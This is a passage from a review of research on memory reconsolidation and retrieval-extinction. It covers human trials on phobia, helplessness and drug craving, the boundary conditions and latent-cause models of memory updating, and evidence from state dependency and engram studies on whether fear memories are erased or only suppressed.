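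Schicktanz and colleagues tried to make old fears easier to change by adding valproic acid, an epilepsy drug. Their idea came from a 2014 mouse study by Gräff and colleagues, in which retrieval-extinction had a lasting effect on day-old fears but not on much older ones. Retrieving a recent memory, but not an old one, briefly made the mice's brains more adaptable, partly by loosening the packaging of DNA so that cells could use certain genes. When the researchers gave the mice a drug that blocks an enzyme that tightens this packaging, retrieval-extinction weakened the old fears as well. Valproic acid blocks enzymes of the same family.

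The trial randomly assigned 54 people with spider phobia to 500 mg of valproic acid or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. Everyone then saw a virtual spider for five seconds as a reminder. Ten minutes later they began half an hour of exposure to virtual spiders. The main outcome was how close they would go to a live house spider three months later, on a scale from 0 (refusing to enter the room) to 12 (holding the spider for at least 20 seconds).

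Among the 48 people analysed, the valproic acid group did not improve significantly more on this test than the placebo group (d = 0.23, p = 0.46). The researchers had planned a sample size that could detect only a large effect, so they could easily have missed a modest one. They also measured 16 other outcomes. The valproic acid group did better by about one standard deviation on two questionnaires about fear of spiders, and both differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests, one only narrowly. The groups did not differ significantly in fear during the encounter with the live spider, heart rate, sweating or startle.

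The questionnaires ask people to imagine meeting a spider, so the drug may have changed what they expected to feel more than what they felt. A placebo effect is less likely because people could not reliably guess which treatment they had received. But the trial cannot show whether the reminder helped, because everyone in the analysis had one. The researchers had planned to include 100 people and two additional groups that would get no reminder, but recruitment was slow, and they stopped after an interim analysis did not support their main prediction. Valproic acid could also have produced the benefit on the questionnaires by strengthening the memory of extinction, as it has done in mice.

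Shiban's trial tests retrieval-extinction more directly because it compared the same therapy with and without a reminder. Its negative result does not rule out a small benefit, but it gives therapists little reason to add the reminder.

### A laboratory model of depression

Depression is a harder test because it does not usually depend on a single cue. In *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*, Forster, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) studied a temporary state of helplessness in a preregistered, double-blind experiment with 60 volunteers. On the first day, the volunteers tried to solve anagrams but usually had too little time. Such repeated failure can convince people that effort is useless, a belief also found in depression.

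On the second day, everyone did arithmetic. One group could solve the problems from the start, which served as ordinary extinction. Another group failed at first, which served as a reminder of the day before, and then succeeded. A third group kept failing, so it had the reminder without extinction. The researchers then had people exercise briefly on a machine, because earlier work suggested that exercise might strengthen the effect. On the third day, everyone tried the anagrams again.

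Motivation and performance fell over the days of testing, and people blamed their failures on their own ability, which suggests that the experiment produced some helplessness. But the researchers found no robust differences between the three groups in behaviour, questionnaire answers or brain waves. An exploratory analysis suggested that BDNF, a protein involved in learning, might have influenced the results, but a new experiment would be needed to confirm this.

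The lack of difference between the groups is hard to interpret because even the people who kept failing on the second day did not clearly do worse than those who succeeded. If success at arithmetic did not reduce helplessness, there was no extinction effect for a reminder to improve. Failing at arithmetic may also have been a poor reminder of failing at anagrams. The experiment does not support using the procedure in depression, but it is only weak evidence against the procedure in general.

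### Craving and addiction

The results in addiction are more encouraging, as the animal experiments on food and drugs would suggest. Xue, Luo and colleagues (2012), in *A Memory Retrieval-Extinction Procedure to Prevent Drug Craving and Relapse*, studied both rats and people. In rats that had learned to seek cocaine or heroin, a reminder ten minutes or an hour before extinction reduced the return of drug seeking, but a reminder six hours before did not. Monfils and colleagues had found the same timing for fear.

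The researchers then studied 66 people who had stopped using heroin. On two consecutive days, people watched a five-minute video and later had an hour of exposure to pictures and objects connected with heroin. One group watched a video of heroin use and began the exposure ten minutes later. A second group watched the same video but waited six hours, and a third watched a neutral video. One day, 30 days and 180 days later, heroin cues caused less craving in the ten-minute group than in the other two. The six-hour group is a particularly useful control because it had the same reminder and amount of exposure. But the researchers measured craving in people living in a treatment centre, so the result does not show whether they would have avoided heroin at home.

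Germeroth, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) followed this up with a randomised trial in 88 smokers, *Effect of a Brief Memory Updating Intervention on Smoking Behavior*. Half watched a short video about smoking and half watched a neutral one. Ten minutes later, everyone spent about an hour exposed to smoking cues without smoking, and they repeated the procedure the next day. The trial could therefore isolate the effect of the reminder, which the valproic acid trial could not do.

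A month later, smoking cues caused less craving in people who had received the reminder, including new cues as well as those used in treatment. These people also smoked about two fewer cigarettes a day than the control group. The difference in craving was moderate and only just significant (p = 0.04), and the groups did not differ significantly in physical reactions to the cues or in how soon people relapsed. The reminder also gave the treated group several extra minutes of exposure to smoking cues, and the trial had no group with a six-hour delay to test whether the timing mattered. Adding the reminder to treatment seems to have helped these smokers for a month, but the trial cannot show that it did so by changing the original memory.

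## Why would retrieval open a memory to change only sometimes?

If every recall made a memory unstable, animals would risk damaging what they knew each time they used it. Supporters of reconsolidation theory think destabilisation exists to let new information into an old memory, so it should happen only when a reminder comes with something new to learn. They call the limits on when this happens boundary conditions. The main ones concern how long the reminder lasts, how old and strong the memory is, and how far the reminder contradicts what the animal expects.

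### Length of the reminder

The length of a reminder seems to determine which memory a drug can damage. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eisenberg and colleagues on medaka, a small fish, that had learned to fear a cue. When the fish saw the cue once and then received an amnesic drug, they lost the fear. When they saw it several times before receiving the drug, the drug disrupted their memory of extinction instead, and they were afraid again the next day. Other researchers found similar results in mice, rats and crabs. Eisenberg and colleagues proposed that the drug damages whichever memory controls behaviour at the time.

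Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020), in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, add a stage between these two, which they call limbo.

| Exposure to the cue alone | Proposed process | Later fear, compared with animals given no drug |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, with nothing unexpected | Retrieval only | The same |
| Brief, with something unexpected | Reconsolidation | Lower |
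| Intermediate | Limbo, in which neither memory is open to change | The same |
| Long or often repeated | Extinction | Higher, because the drug blocks extinction |

An amnesic drug should therefore reduce fear after only one of the four kinds of exposure.

### Age and strength of the memory

Suzuki and colleagues showed in 2004 that stronger memories need longer reminders. Three minutes back in the chamber was enough to destabilise an ordinary fear of the place, but a strong fear needed ten. Reichelt and Lee found that the same reminder led to extinction of a weak memory for a reward and to reconsolidation of a strong one. These results are consistent if a stronger memory needs more contrary evidence, first to destabilise and then to undergo extinction.

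Early experiments suggested that memories older than two weeks no longer destabilise. Later experiments found that these memories do destabilise if the reminder lasts longer. Vaverková and colleagues also mention cocaine memories that could still be changed after many weeks. They conclude that a memory's age and strength limit how well a particular reminder can destabilise it, but do not make it permanently resistant to change. They also cite a small clinical trial in which people with a spider phobia expected to have to pick up a tarantula, but the researchers stopped them just before they did. Propranolol then reduced the phobia.

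The effect of surroundings is less predictable. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reviews studies in which a reminder destabilised a memory only in the place where the animal had learned it, and others in which it destabilised a strong memory only in a new place. Nader's rats, which lost their fear after anisomycin, had heard the reminder in an unfamiliar chamber. To test the effect of surroundings in people, the researchers showed 39 volunteers a frightening picture against either the original background or a new one, such as a garden instead of a living room. Propranolol did not reduce fear in either group, so the researchers could not tell whether the background mattered.

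### Prediction error

The length of the reminder and the age and strength of the memory may all matter because they affect prediction error. In the usual account, a reminder destabilises a memory when it moderately contradicts the animal's expectations. If there is no contradiction, there is nothing to update, and if there is too much, the animal forms a new memory.

The best-known human evidence comes from Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2013), in *Prediction error governs pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear*. Volunteers learned to fear a cue, and later received a reminder of it with propranolol. The researchers varied whether the reminder told people anything new about the shock. According to the summary in *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation*, when the reminder carried new information, people no longer startled more at the cue, even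 after unexpected shocks. When it only repeated what they had learned, the treatment did not work.

Sevenster and colleagues concluded that reconsolidation requires prediction error, and that this error depends on the original training as well as the reminder. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether a reminder will surprise someone without knowing what that person had learned.

The conclusion depends on propranolol causing amnesia, and several experiments have failed to show that it does. In *Better, worse, or different than expected*, Gerlicher, Verweij and Kindt (2022) tested whether a memory opens to change only when the outcome is better or worse than expected, or also when it is different but equally unpleasant. Propranolol did not reduce fear after either kind of surprise, so the experiment could not answer the question.

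In *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear*, Cahill and colleagues report a result that fits the theory poorly. In one retrieval-extinction experiment, 25 rats learned to fear a clicking sound by hearing it with a shock three times. The next day, some heard the clicks once without a shock, others heard them once with a shock, and the rest stayed in their home cages. An hour later, all of them began extinction, in which they heard the clicks 19 times without a shock. The following day, the rats heard the clicks with a shock once more, and a day after that the researchers measured how much fear they had relearned.

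Rats that received the expected shock with their reminder froze significantly less than rats without a reminder (p = 0.014). If the benefit of a reminder depends on prediction error, they should have done no better. Rats given the usual reminder without a shock also froze less, but not significantly (p = 0.098).

The rats might still have been learning after three pairings, in which case another shock would have been partly unexpected. Cahill and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 24 rats and about twice as much conditioning, enough for fear to reach its maximum. This time both reminders reduced relearning compared with no reminder (p = 0.002 without the shock and p = 0.038 with it). The two reminder groups did not differ significantly, although groups of about eight are too small to show that the reminders worked equally well. In a further experiment, time in the chamber without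 the clicks did not have the same effect.

The researchers also tried to prevent destabilisation directly by blocking dopamine D1 receptors in the amygdala before the reminder. They expected this to remove the benefit of retrieval-extinction. Instead, the reminder reduced relearning in rats that received the drug (p = 0.030) and made no difference in rats that received an inactive fluid (p = 0.909). This is weaker evidence than the experiments with shocks, because the test of whether the drug changed the reminder's effect was not significant (p = 0.08) and the rats given the inactive fluid showed no benefit that the drug could have removed.

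Cahill and colleagues suggest that a reminder prepares the brain to store extinction more firmly and leaves the original memory unchanged. They acknowledge evidence against this for fear of places. Piñeyro and colleagues first found how long a reminder had to last for midazolam to weaken the fear, then showed that extinction prevented relearning only after a reminder of that length.

Sevenster's and Cahill's findings could both be correct, because one experiment used a drug and the other used extinction. Prediction error might be necessary for drug-induced amnesia, while retrieval-extinction works in some other way. If so, a reminder that was not surprising enough would not explain failures of retrieval-extinction.

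### Can a failed experiment count against the theory?

Researchers usually infer destabilisation from later amnesia, so they can attribute any failed treatment to a lack of destabilisation. Vaverková and colleagues, who favour reconsolidation, acknowledge that this could make the theory unfalsifiable. The problem is worse because a reminder can fail by being either too surprising or not surprising enough.

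In a trial of propranolol for fear of dental surgery, the drug did not help. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* suggests "in hindsight" that there may have been no prediction error, because the first operation was as unpleasant as the patients had feared. That could explain why the drug had no benefit, but not why the placebo group tended to do better, or why its advantage became significant (p = 0.04) when the researchers left out four patients who had felt little anxiety during the first operation.

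By the same reasoning, researchers can treat a success as evidence that the memory was destabilised. *Destabilizing Different Strengths of Fear Memories Requires Different Degrees of Prediction Error* reports an experiment in which people learned an unusually strong fear. After a single reminder without a shock, extinction prevented spontaneous recovery but not reinstatement. After a reminder with several prediction errors, it prevented both. The researchers infer that the second reminder destabilised the memory, although they admit that the first may only have strengthened extinction. They had no separate sign of destabilisation, so they cannot rule out that the second did the same.

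Defenders have two main replies. The first is that researchers can vary a boundary condition while keeping everything else the same. In Suzuki's experiment, a strong memory resisted the drug after a short reminder but became vulnerable after a longer one, which a theory that only explained failures after the fact would not have predicted. Piñeyro's experiment went further by using a drug's effect to choose a reminder, then testing that choice with a different treatment. But the experiment relied on midazolam, whose effect other laboratories have struggled to reproduce. Such experiments are also uncommon. Vaverková and colleagues write that researchers have usually discovered boundary conditions when a reminder failed, and have seldom predicted them.

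The other reply is to look for a sign of destabilisation that does not depend on later amnesia. In 2013, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt claimed that their experiment provided the first such sign in people. Their *Prediction error demarcates the transition from retrieval, to reconsolidation, to new learning* (2014) identifies this sign as the change in people's expectation of a shock, which researchers can check before they know whether the treatment worked.

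Changes in expectation measure surprise, or prediction error, but surprise may not be enough to destabilise a memory. According to *Over the Edge*, a study of spider fear, prediction error is necessary for reconsolidation but not sufficient, because the amount also matters. The measure is therefore better at identifying reminders that should fail than reminders that are certain to succeed. When Stemerding and colleagues tried to repeat the 2014 experiment, even the people whose expectations had fallen kept their fear.

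Markers in the brain would be more direct. Besides AMPA receptor exchange and protein breakdown, Vaverková and colleagues list the balance between two kinds of NMDA receptor. Mice with an excess of one kind kept a stable fear memory after a reminder that destabilised it in other mice. Dopamine is a less useful marker. Destabilisation seems to need it, but a drug that activates D1 receptors did not destabilise a strong memory when the reminder was too weak. None of these markers can yet be used to detect destabilisation while it is happening.

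Elsey (2020), in *Fighting against fear*, a thesis that includes a review of human reconsolidation research, sets out four signs to look for when a treatment does work:

- The treatment needs the reminder, and the reminder needs the treatment.
- The treatment no longer works once the reconsolidation window has closed, at most six hours after the reminder.
- It changes the reminded memory and leaves others alone.
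- It shows its effect later, but not immediately.

Even all four together would show only that a result is consistent with reconsolidation, because another process might produce the same behaviour. They also cannot show whether a reminder destabilised a memory that the treatment left intact.

### The latent-cause model

Gershman and colleagues propose that boundary conditions follow from how an animal interprets a reminder. In their model, which has no separate reconsolidation process, an animal divides its experience into situations, each with a hidden source called a latent cause. One cause might produce tones with shocks and another tones alone. The animal keeps a separate association between tone and shock for each cause. On every trial, it estimates which cause is active and mainly changes the association for that cause.

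The estimate begins with a prior, which is how likely each cause is before the animal knows whether a shock will occur. For a cause the animal has met before, the prior is proportional to

Σ 1 / (time since each earlier trial with that cause)

and for a completely new cause it is proportional to a constant, α, which the paper sets at 0.1. This builds in two assumptions, that there are few causes and that a cause tends to persist for a while. A familiar cause therefore starts with an advantage, which shrinks with time.

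The second part is the likelihood, which measures how well each cause explains what happened. For a single tone it is proportional to

exp(−(r − V)² / 2σ²)

where r is 1 if there is a shock and 0 if there is not, V is the strength of that cause's association, and σ² is 0.4. Suppose the old cause has a V of 1 and the shock fails to occur. The likelihood is then exp(−1.25), or 0.29. A new cause starts with a V of 0, which fits the missing shock perfectly and gives a likelihood of 1. Missing one expected shock therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the old cause by about 0.29. The tone itself makes little difference, because it is the same in conditioning and extinction.

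Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the probability q that each cause is at work. The animal then updates each association:

ΔV = ηq(r − V)

The learning rate η is 0.3. The learning rule is nearly the Rescorla-Wagner rule, except that a trial changes a cause's associations only in proportion to that cause's probability. If α is 0, the animal never infers a new cause, and the two models are the same.

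### A worked example

The following case is simplified and is not one of the paper's simulations. Suppose the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of the old cause when extinction begins. The model gives about these odds if an animal has received 11 pairings, one unit of time apart, and the first trial without a shock comes one unit later. Suppose also that each trial without a shock multiplies the odds by 0.2, and that all these trials share one cause, either the old one or a new one.

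| Trials without shock | Odds for the old cause | Probability of the old cause | Strength of the original association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 to 1 | 97% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.24 to 1 | 19% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 1 | 5% | 0.58 |

The first two trials mostly change the old memory. By the third, the animal probably thinks it is in a new situation, and further trials teach it about that situation instead. The strength of the original association stops falling at a little under 0.58. Under the simple Rescorla-Wagner rule, it would have dropped to 0.24 after four trials and kept falling.

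The full model recalculates the likelihood as the association weakens, so the odds do not fall by the same factor every time. But as in the example, a larger prediction error causes more learning and also makes the animal more likely to assign the trial to a new cause. Because these effects oppose each other, Gershman and colleagues expect the old memory to change most when the error is moderate.

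The prior also explains spontaneous recovery. If extinction ended one unit of time ago and conditioning ended 21 units ago, an extinction trial counts 21 times as much as a conditioning trial. After another 200 units, it counts only about 1.1 times as much, so the fear memory has nearly as much weight as the extinction memory. The passage of time alone can never give the fear memory more weight, so the model predicts that recovery will always be incomplete. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few experiments, including some by Brooks and Bouton, seem to conflict with this prediction.

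### How the model explains boundary conditions

An old memory is harder to change because the prior probability of its cause shrinks with time. With the paper's settings, the odds of the old cause after three pairings are about 1.4 to 1 a day later and about 0.15 to 1 a month later. A reminder after a month is therefore more likely to start a new memory than to edit the old one. A strong memory is also harder to change, because a missing shock contradicts it more.

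The model represents an amnesic drug by weakening each association in proportion to the probability of its cause. After one reminder, the old cause is more likely, so the drug damages the fear memory; after several, a new cause is more likely, and the drug damages the extinction memory instead, as it did in Eisenberg's fish. The model can also explain an experiment in which a drug was given after the second of two reminders. The drug did not reduce fear when the reminders were an hour apart, but it became more effective as the gap increased to a week. In the model, a longer gap makes the second reminder less likely to be a continuation of extinction and more likely to be a return of the old situation.

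In this model, the "unstable" memory is the one whose cause the animal thinks is currently active. The model includes no molecular details, so it could be correct whether or not a reminder triggers a special biological state.

### What happens during the pause

The model also explains why an isolated reminder should differ from the first tone of ordinary extinction. It assumes that the animal keeps thinking about a trial after it ends. The animal estimates the cause, adjusts the association, then uses the adjusted association to estimate the cause again. It can do this up to three times if there is time before the next trial.

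A rat received three pairings the day before and has just heard a tone without a shock. If V starts at 1 and we ignore the small effect of the tone, the calculation for this rat is roughly as follows.

| Pass | Probability of the old cause | Strength of the original association afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.73 |

Each pass weakens the association, which makes the missing shock less surprising and the old cause more plausible. In ordinary extinction, the next tone arrives after the first pass, while the association is still strong, and the rat soon infers a new cause. A pause allows more passes, so the old cause explains the next tones better and they continue to weaken the original fear. If the pause is too long, the gap makes a new cause more plausible, and the benefit disappears.

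The timing is only approximate. In the simulation, where 20 units represent 24 hours, a pause of 3 units (about 3.6 hours) worked and one of 100 units (five days) did not. In the rats studied by Monfils and colleagues, the benefit was gone by six hours. Gershman and colleagues aimed to reproduce the pattern of results, not exact times, and they chose a limit of three passes because it fitted the data best. The model therefore shows how a window could arise, but it did not predict when the window would close.

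*A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* describes another model of this kind, in which a pause of 5 units left less fear than a pause of 1 or 100, so the result does not depend on one set of equations. But the simulation was designed to reproduce the same experiments, so it is not independent evidence that the effect exists.

### Testing the model

If large errors make an animal infer a new cause, smaller ones should keep it editing the old memory, even without a reminder. This is the model's most distinctive prediction, and Gershman's group had already tested it, with an earlier version of the theory, in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*. For some rats, shocks still followed the tone at the start of extinction but became less and less frequent. Their fear showed neither spontaneous recovery nor reinstatement. Fear did return after ordinary extinction,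 and also when the shocks became more frequent, which suggests that the order of the shocks mattered and not just their presence.

*Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (Kennedy, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction again after the 2017 model appeared, and also found that less fear returned after gradual extinction. This result supports the model better than its account of retrieval-extinction does, because the model came before these experiments. But less return of fear is only indirect evidence that the original memory changed.

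Cahill's experiments are harder to interpret. When the reminder includes the expected shock, the original association does not weaken during the pause, so the model's main explanation for the benefit does not apply. But the shock also makes the old cause recent. With the paper's settings, giving this reminder one time unit before extinction raises the prior odds for the old cause from about 1.4 to about 11, which could lead the rat to edit the old memory. Only a full simulation could show which effect is larger.

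The pause would be easier to test. Gershman and colleagues predict that giving rats a task during the pause should stop them thinking about the reminder and remove the benefit of retrieval-extinction. Under reconsolidation theory, there is no obvious reason for a task to matter if the reminder has already destabilised the memory. But the test would need a laboratory where retrieval-extinction works reliably.

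The failed replications are a more serious problem for this part of the model. Gershman and colleagues attribute one early failure to the age of the memory and another to using different rooms for conditioning and extinction. Neither explanation fits Luyten and Beckers's close replication. The model could still explain their result if their rats were quicker to infer new causes, which a higher α would represent. But without separate evidence about α, that explanation would be as circular as saying that the reminder had failed to destabilise the memory.

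Researchers could avoid the circularity by estimating α from each animal's earlier behaviour. Gershman and colleagues cite work in which differences in the tendency α represents predicted how much spontaneous recovery individuals showed, and they suggest that it should also predict whose memories a reminder can change. If it did not, the model's account of retrieval-extinction would be in doubt. Its account of ordinary extinction could still hold, because that account does not depend on whether a reminder and a pause make any difference.

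## If fear does not return, is the memory gone?

A treatment that keeps fear from returning may not have erased the memory. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, use spontaneous recovery, reinstatement and renewal to judge whether a treatment has erased a fear. By that standard, the first retrieval-extinction experiments in rats and people achieved erasure.

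Fear may fail to return because the animal cannot retrieve an intact memory, because a strong extinction memory suppresses it, or because the treatment weakened the original trace. The difficulty of telling these apart predates reconsolidation research. *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early account of memory loss after brain injury, whose author thought it "equally warranted" to suppose that the record had disappeared or that it remained but could no longer be revived.

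### Amnesia that a second dose reverses

Most researchers take amnesia after a reminder to mean that the brain failed to store the memory again. Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues challenged this view in 2015, in *Integration of New Information with Active Memory Accounts for Retrograde Amnesia*. Chalkia and colleagues, who modelled their propranolol experiment on this work, describe the method. Rats received a shock when they escaped from a white compartment, so a rat that remembered the shock would later stay inside. Two days later, the researchers briefly returned the rats to the compartment as a reminder and injected them with cycloheximide. They tested the rats two days after that.

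Rats that received salt water just before the test no longer avoided the shock, as reconsolidation theory predicts. But rats that received cycloheximide again before the test avoided it as if they had never lost the memory. A drug that blocks protein synthesis should not rebuild a memory that depends on new proteins, so the memory had probably survived. The researchers could also reverse the amnesia when they had caused it by injecting the drug into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain or directly into the hippocampus.

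They then used lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick but does not block protein synthesis. The rats drank sugar water, had the reminder, and received the injection. Later they showed amnesia for the shock, but the amnesia was reversed if they received a second dose before the test. They had also learned to avoid the sugar water, so their brains could still form a lasting memory after the injection. A treatment can therefore cause amnesia after a reminder without stopping the brain from making proteins.

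Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2019), in *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis*, explain these results by state dependency, the tendency to remember something better in the bodily state in which one learned it. They accept that a reminder opens a memory to new information, but argue that this information includes how the drug makes the animal feel, which becomes one of the cues for recalling the memory. An animal tested without the drug would then lack that cue and seem to have forgotten. Similarly, fear extinguished under a tranquilliser returns without the drug.

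State dependency also explains why amnesia takes hours to appear. A few hours after the injection, the animal still feels the drug's effects, which cue recall of the memory. By the next day the drug has worn off and the cue is gone. Nader and colleagues saw the same delay in rats given anisomycin, and took it to mean that the memory had failed to stabilise. Since both explanations account for the delay, it is not evidence for one over the other.

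Some of the support comes from experiments without amnesic drugs. In the 1970s, researchers caused amnesia in rats by chilling them, then reversed it by chilling them again before the test. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio also cite a study in which animals were reminded of a frightening place while they were thirsty. The animals later showed less fear unless they were thirsty again. Thirst is unlikely to have blocked storage of the memory.

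The theory has several difficulties. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio acknowledge four studies in which repeating the treatment did not restore the memory, although the dose or timing may have been wrong. Gershman and colleagues point out that a missing cue cannot explain why some treatments given after a reminder strengthen a memory. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio reply that these treatments work by arousing the animal, but they admit that several substances that improve memory do not usually cause arousal. Gershman and colleagues nevertheless regard the 2015 result as striking evidence for state dependency. When they added the drug as a cue in their latent-cause model, the simulation matched the result.

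An experiment on chicks is harder to explain with this theory. *Non-competitive NMDA antagonist MK-801 prevents memory reconsolidation impairment* reports that MK-801, given before a reminder, caused amnesia in 28 chicks, and anisomycin did the same in 22. The 20 chicks that received both drugs had normal memory. If amnesia comes from an unusual bodily state, two drugs together should produce a state at least as unusual as either one alone. The result is also hard to reconcile with a simple reconsolidation account, because if MK-801 protected the memory from anisomycin by keeping it stable, it is unclear why MK-801 alone caused amnesia. The reminder came only two hours after training, so these memories may not yet have been fully stable.

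People given the usual 40 mg of propranolol generally cannot tell whether they have taken the drug or a placebo. A drug state that people don't notice could still act as a cue, but Chalkia and colleagues think this is less likely than with a powerful drug such as cycloheximide. Their own experiment could not settle the question because it produced no amnesia.

Animal researchers have also had trouble reproducing the effect. *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* reports a series of experiments with propranolol, rapamycin, anisomycin and cycloheximide, including an exact repeat of an earlier experiment in which propranolol had worked. None of the drugs caused amnesia for a feared tone when given after a reminder, even though the researchers varied the strength of the shock and other details to improve their chances. State dependency and failed storage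 are therefore both explanations for an effect that some laboratories cannot produce.

Retrieval-extinction uses no drug, so state dependency applies to it less directly. But the drug experiments show that an animal can seem amnesic in an ordinary test and still have the memory, and that researchers may detect the memory only if they try the right cue.

### Recovering a memory with light

Researchers can also bypass cues by activating the neurons that took part in learning, called engram cells after an old word for the physical trace of a memory. In *Where is the engram*, Ryan briefly describes an experiment that he and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2015.

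The team used mice with a genetic modification that marked neurons when they became active. An antibiotic in the food kept this system off until the day before training, so the marked cells were mostly those active around the time the mice learned. These cells produced a protein that made them fire when blue light reached them through an implant in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The mice received shocks in a chamber, followed immediately by an injection of anisomycin or salt water.

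| Day after training | Test | Salt water (10 mice) | Anisomycin (8 mice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training chamber, no light | Much freezing | Significantly less freezing |
| 2 | Different chamber, light off | No freezing | No freezing |
| 2 | Different chamber, light on | Freezing | Freezing, to a similar degree |
| 3 | Training chamber, no light | Much freezing | Significantly less freezing |

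Light produced fear in mice that no longer responded normally to the chamber. The effect did not last, and the mice were still amnesic the next day.

Two control experiments make it unlikely that the light itself frightens mice. In one, the team marked cells while mice explored the chamber without a shock, and light later caused no freezing. In the other, the team disrupted learning by silencing a neighbouring part of the hippocampus during training. Light did not recover a memory in those mice, so the method seems to work only if a memory has formed.

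The team found the same kind of recovery with cycloheximide instead of anisomycin, and when it marked amygdala cells in mice that had learned to fear a tone. In another experiment, mice avoided the part of a chamber where the light came on. Light also recovered a fear memory when the researchers had caused the amnesia after a reminder rather than after the original training. Blocking reconsolidation can therefore leave at least part of a memory in place.

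The researchers found that in mice given salt water, engram cells had stronger synapses than neighbouring cells and more dendritic spines, the small projections on which neurons receive most of their excitatory signals. Anisomycin eliminated both differences. But engram cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to engram cells in the next region of the hippocampus than to other cells there. The team proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while the strength of the synapses determines how easily the animal can retrieve it. Ryan argues that this lets an animal make a memory less accessible without losing it. In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018) call such a trace "silent".

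The evidence has limits. Light activates many cells at once, so it may produce fear without anything like ordinary recall. With eight to ten mice in a group, similar freezing does not prove that the two memories were equally strong. The dose of anisomycin was low enough that engram cells still made the light-sensitive protein, although it reduced another protein that neurons make when active. A more complete block of protein synthesis might have left less of the memory to recover.

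Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, agree that the amnesia was a failure of retrieval but reject the idea that missing structural changes caused it. Their experiments give a reason to doubt that idea, because a second dose of cycloheximide restored the memory even though it would not be expected to rebuild dendritic spines. Both findings could still be right if the drug's effects on the body provide enough extra input to activate a weakly connected engram. Researchers could test this by giving amnesic mice a second dose of anisomycin and checking whether the original engram cells become active in the training chamber.

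### Does the reminder strengthen extinction?

In retrieval-extinction, the extinction training itself could be suppressing the fear. A reminder may strengthen the extinction memory or tie it less closely to the place where the animal learned it. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect*, a review from the University of Cambridge, calls this the extinction-facilitation account.

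Other treatments can strengthen ordinary extinction enough to limit the return of fear in the usual tests. According to the review, rats given D-cycloserine after extinction, a drug that boosts NMDA receptors, resisted reinstatement. They also lost some of their fear of other cues that had predicted a shock. L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, reduced spontaneous recovery and renewal when given after extinction. Neither treatment involved a separate reminder.

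In one set of experiments, rats explored an unfamiliar open space before extinction training for their fear of a chamber. Exploring an hour before extinction strengthened the extinction memory, but exploring six hours before did not. The benefit lasted up to a week and resisted reinstatement. The open space was not a reminder of the shock, so its benefit probably does not depend on destabilising the fear memory, although Monfils and colleagues had taken a similar pattern of timing as evidence that extinction worked by changing an unstable memory. Exploring the space an hour after extinction also helped, as did reminder tones played after extinction in Ponnusamy and colleagues' rat experiments.

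The novelty experiments show that a time limit of a few hours is weak evidence for reconsolidation. They do not prove that reminders work the same way. The experiments concerned fear of a place, which depends more on the hippocampus than fear of a tone does.

*Characterization of Fear Memory Reconsolidation* (Duvarci and Nader, 2004) addressed a similar objection to the drug studies and reported that two different tests ruled out stronger extinction as the explanation for amnesia after a reminder. That makes sense, because such drugs also weaken extinction. But the argument does not apply to retrieval-extinction, where the animal receives no such drug and goes through a full extinction session.

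### Comparing the molecules

The Cambridge review proposes to settle the matter by comparing the molecules the brain uses for reconsolidation and extinction. If retrieval-extinction rewrites the original memory, it should need the molecules that destabilise a memory. If it strengthens extinction, it should produce more of the changes specific to extinction. The table gives some of the most useful comparisons.

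| Molecule | Reminder and reconsolidation | Ordinary extinction | Retrieval-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMDA receptors with a GluN2B part, in the amygdala | Needed for destabilisation | Needed for fear to decline during the session | Untested when the review appeared in 2019 |
| Calcineurin, in the amygdala | No significant rise, and not needed | Rises, and needed for extinction to last | Untested when the review appeared in 2019 |
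| L-type calcium channels, in fear of a place | Needed for destabilisation | Needed for extinction to last | Needed after the reminder, but not after extinction |
| ERK, in fear of a cue | Needed | Needed | Cannot distinguish the accounts |
| Zif268, in the prefrontal cortex | Rises in the prelimbic region only | No significant change | Rises in the prelimbic and infralimbic regions |

The main finding is that reconsolidation and extinction overlap considerably. Both depend on ERK, for example, an enzyme that helps turn signals at the synapse into lasting changes. ERK activity after retrieval-extinction would therefore show only that the animal was learning something.

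The calcium-channel result is the table's best support for reconsolidation. Flavell and colleagues blocked these channels with the drug nimodipine. This stopped retrieval-extinction from slowing the relearning of fear when they gave the drug after the reminder, but not when they gave it after extinction. The timing suggests an event triggered by the reminder, possibly destabilisation. But exploring a new place can strengthen extinction, and that effect also needs these channels. According to the review, the reminder may therefore have made extinction less dependent on its surroundings.

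The results for Zif268 do not clearly favour either account. In the studies the review compares, retrieval-extinction raised levels of this protein in the infralimbic cortex, a region important for extinction, but neither ordinary extinction nor a reminder alone did so. Combining a reminder with extinction may have an effect that neither has alone, or the studies may differ for some other reason.

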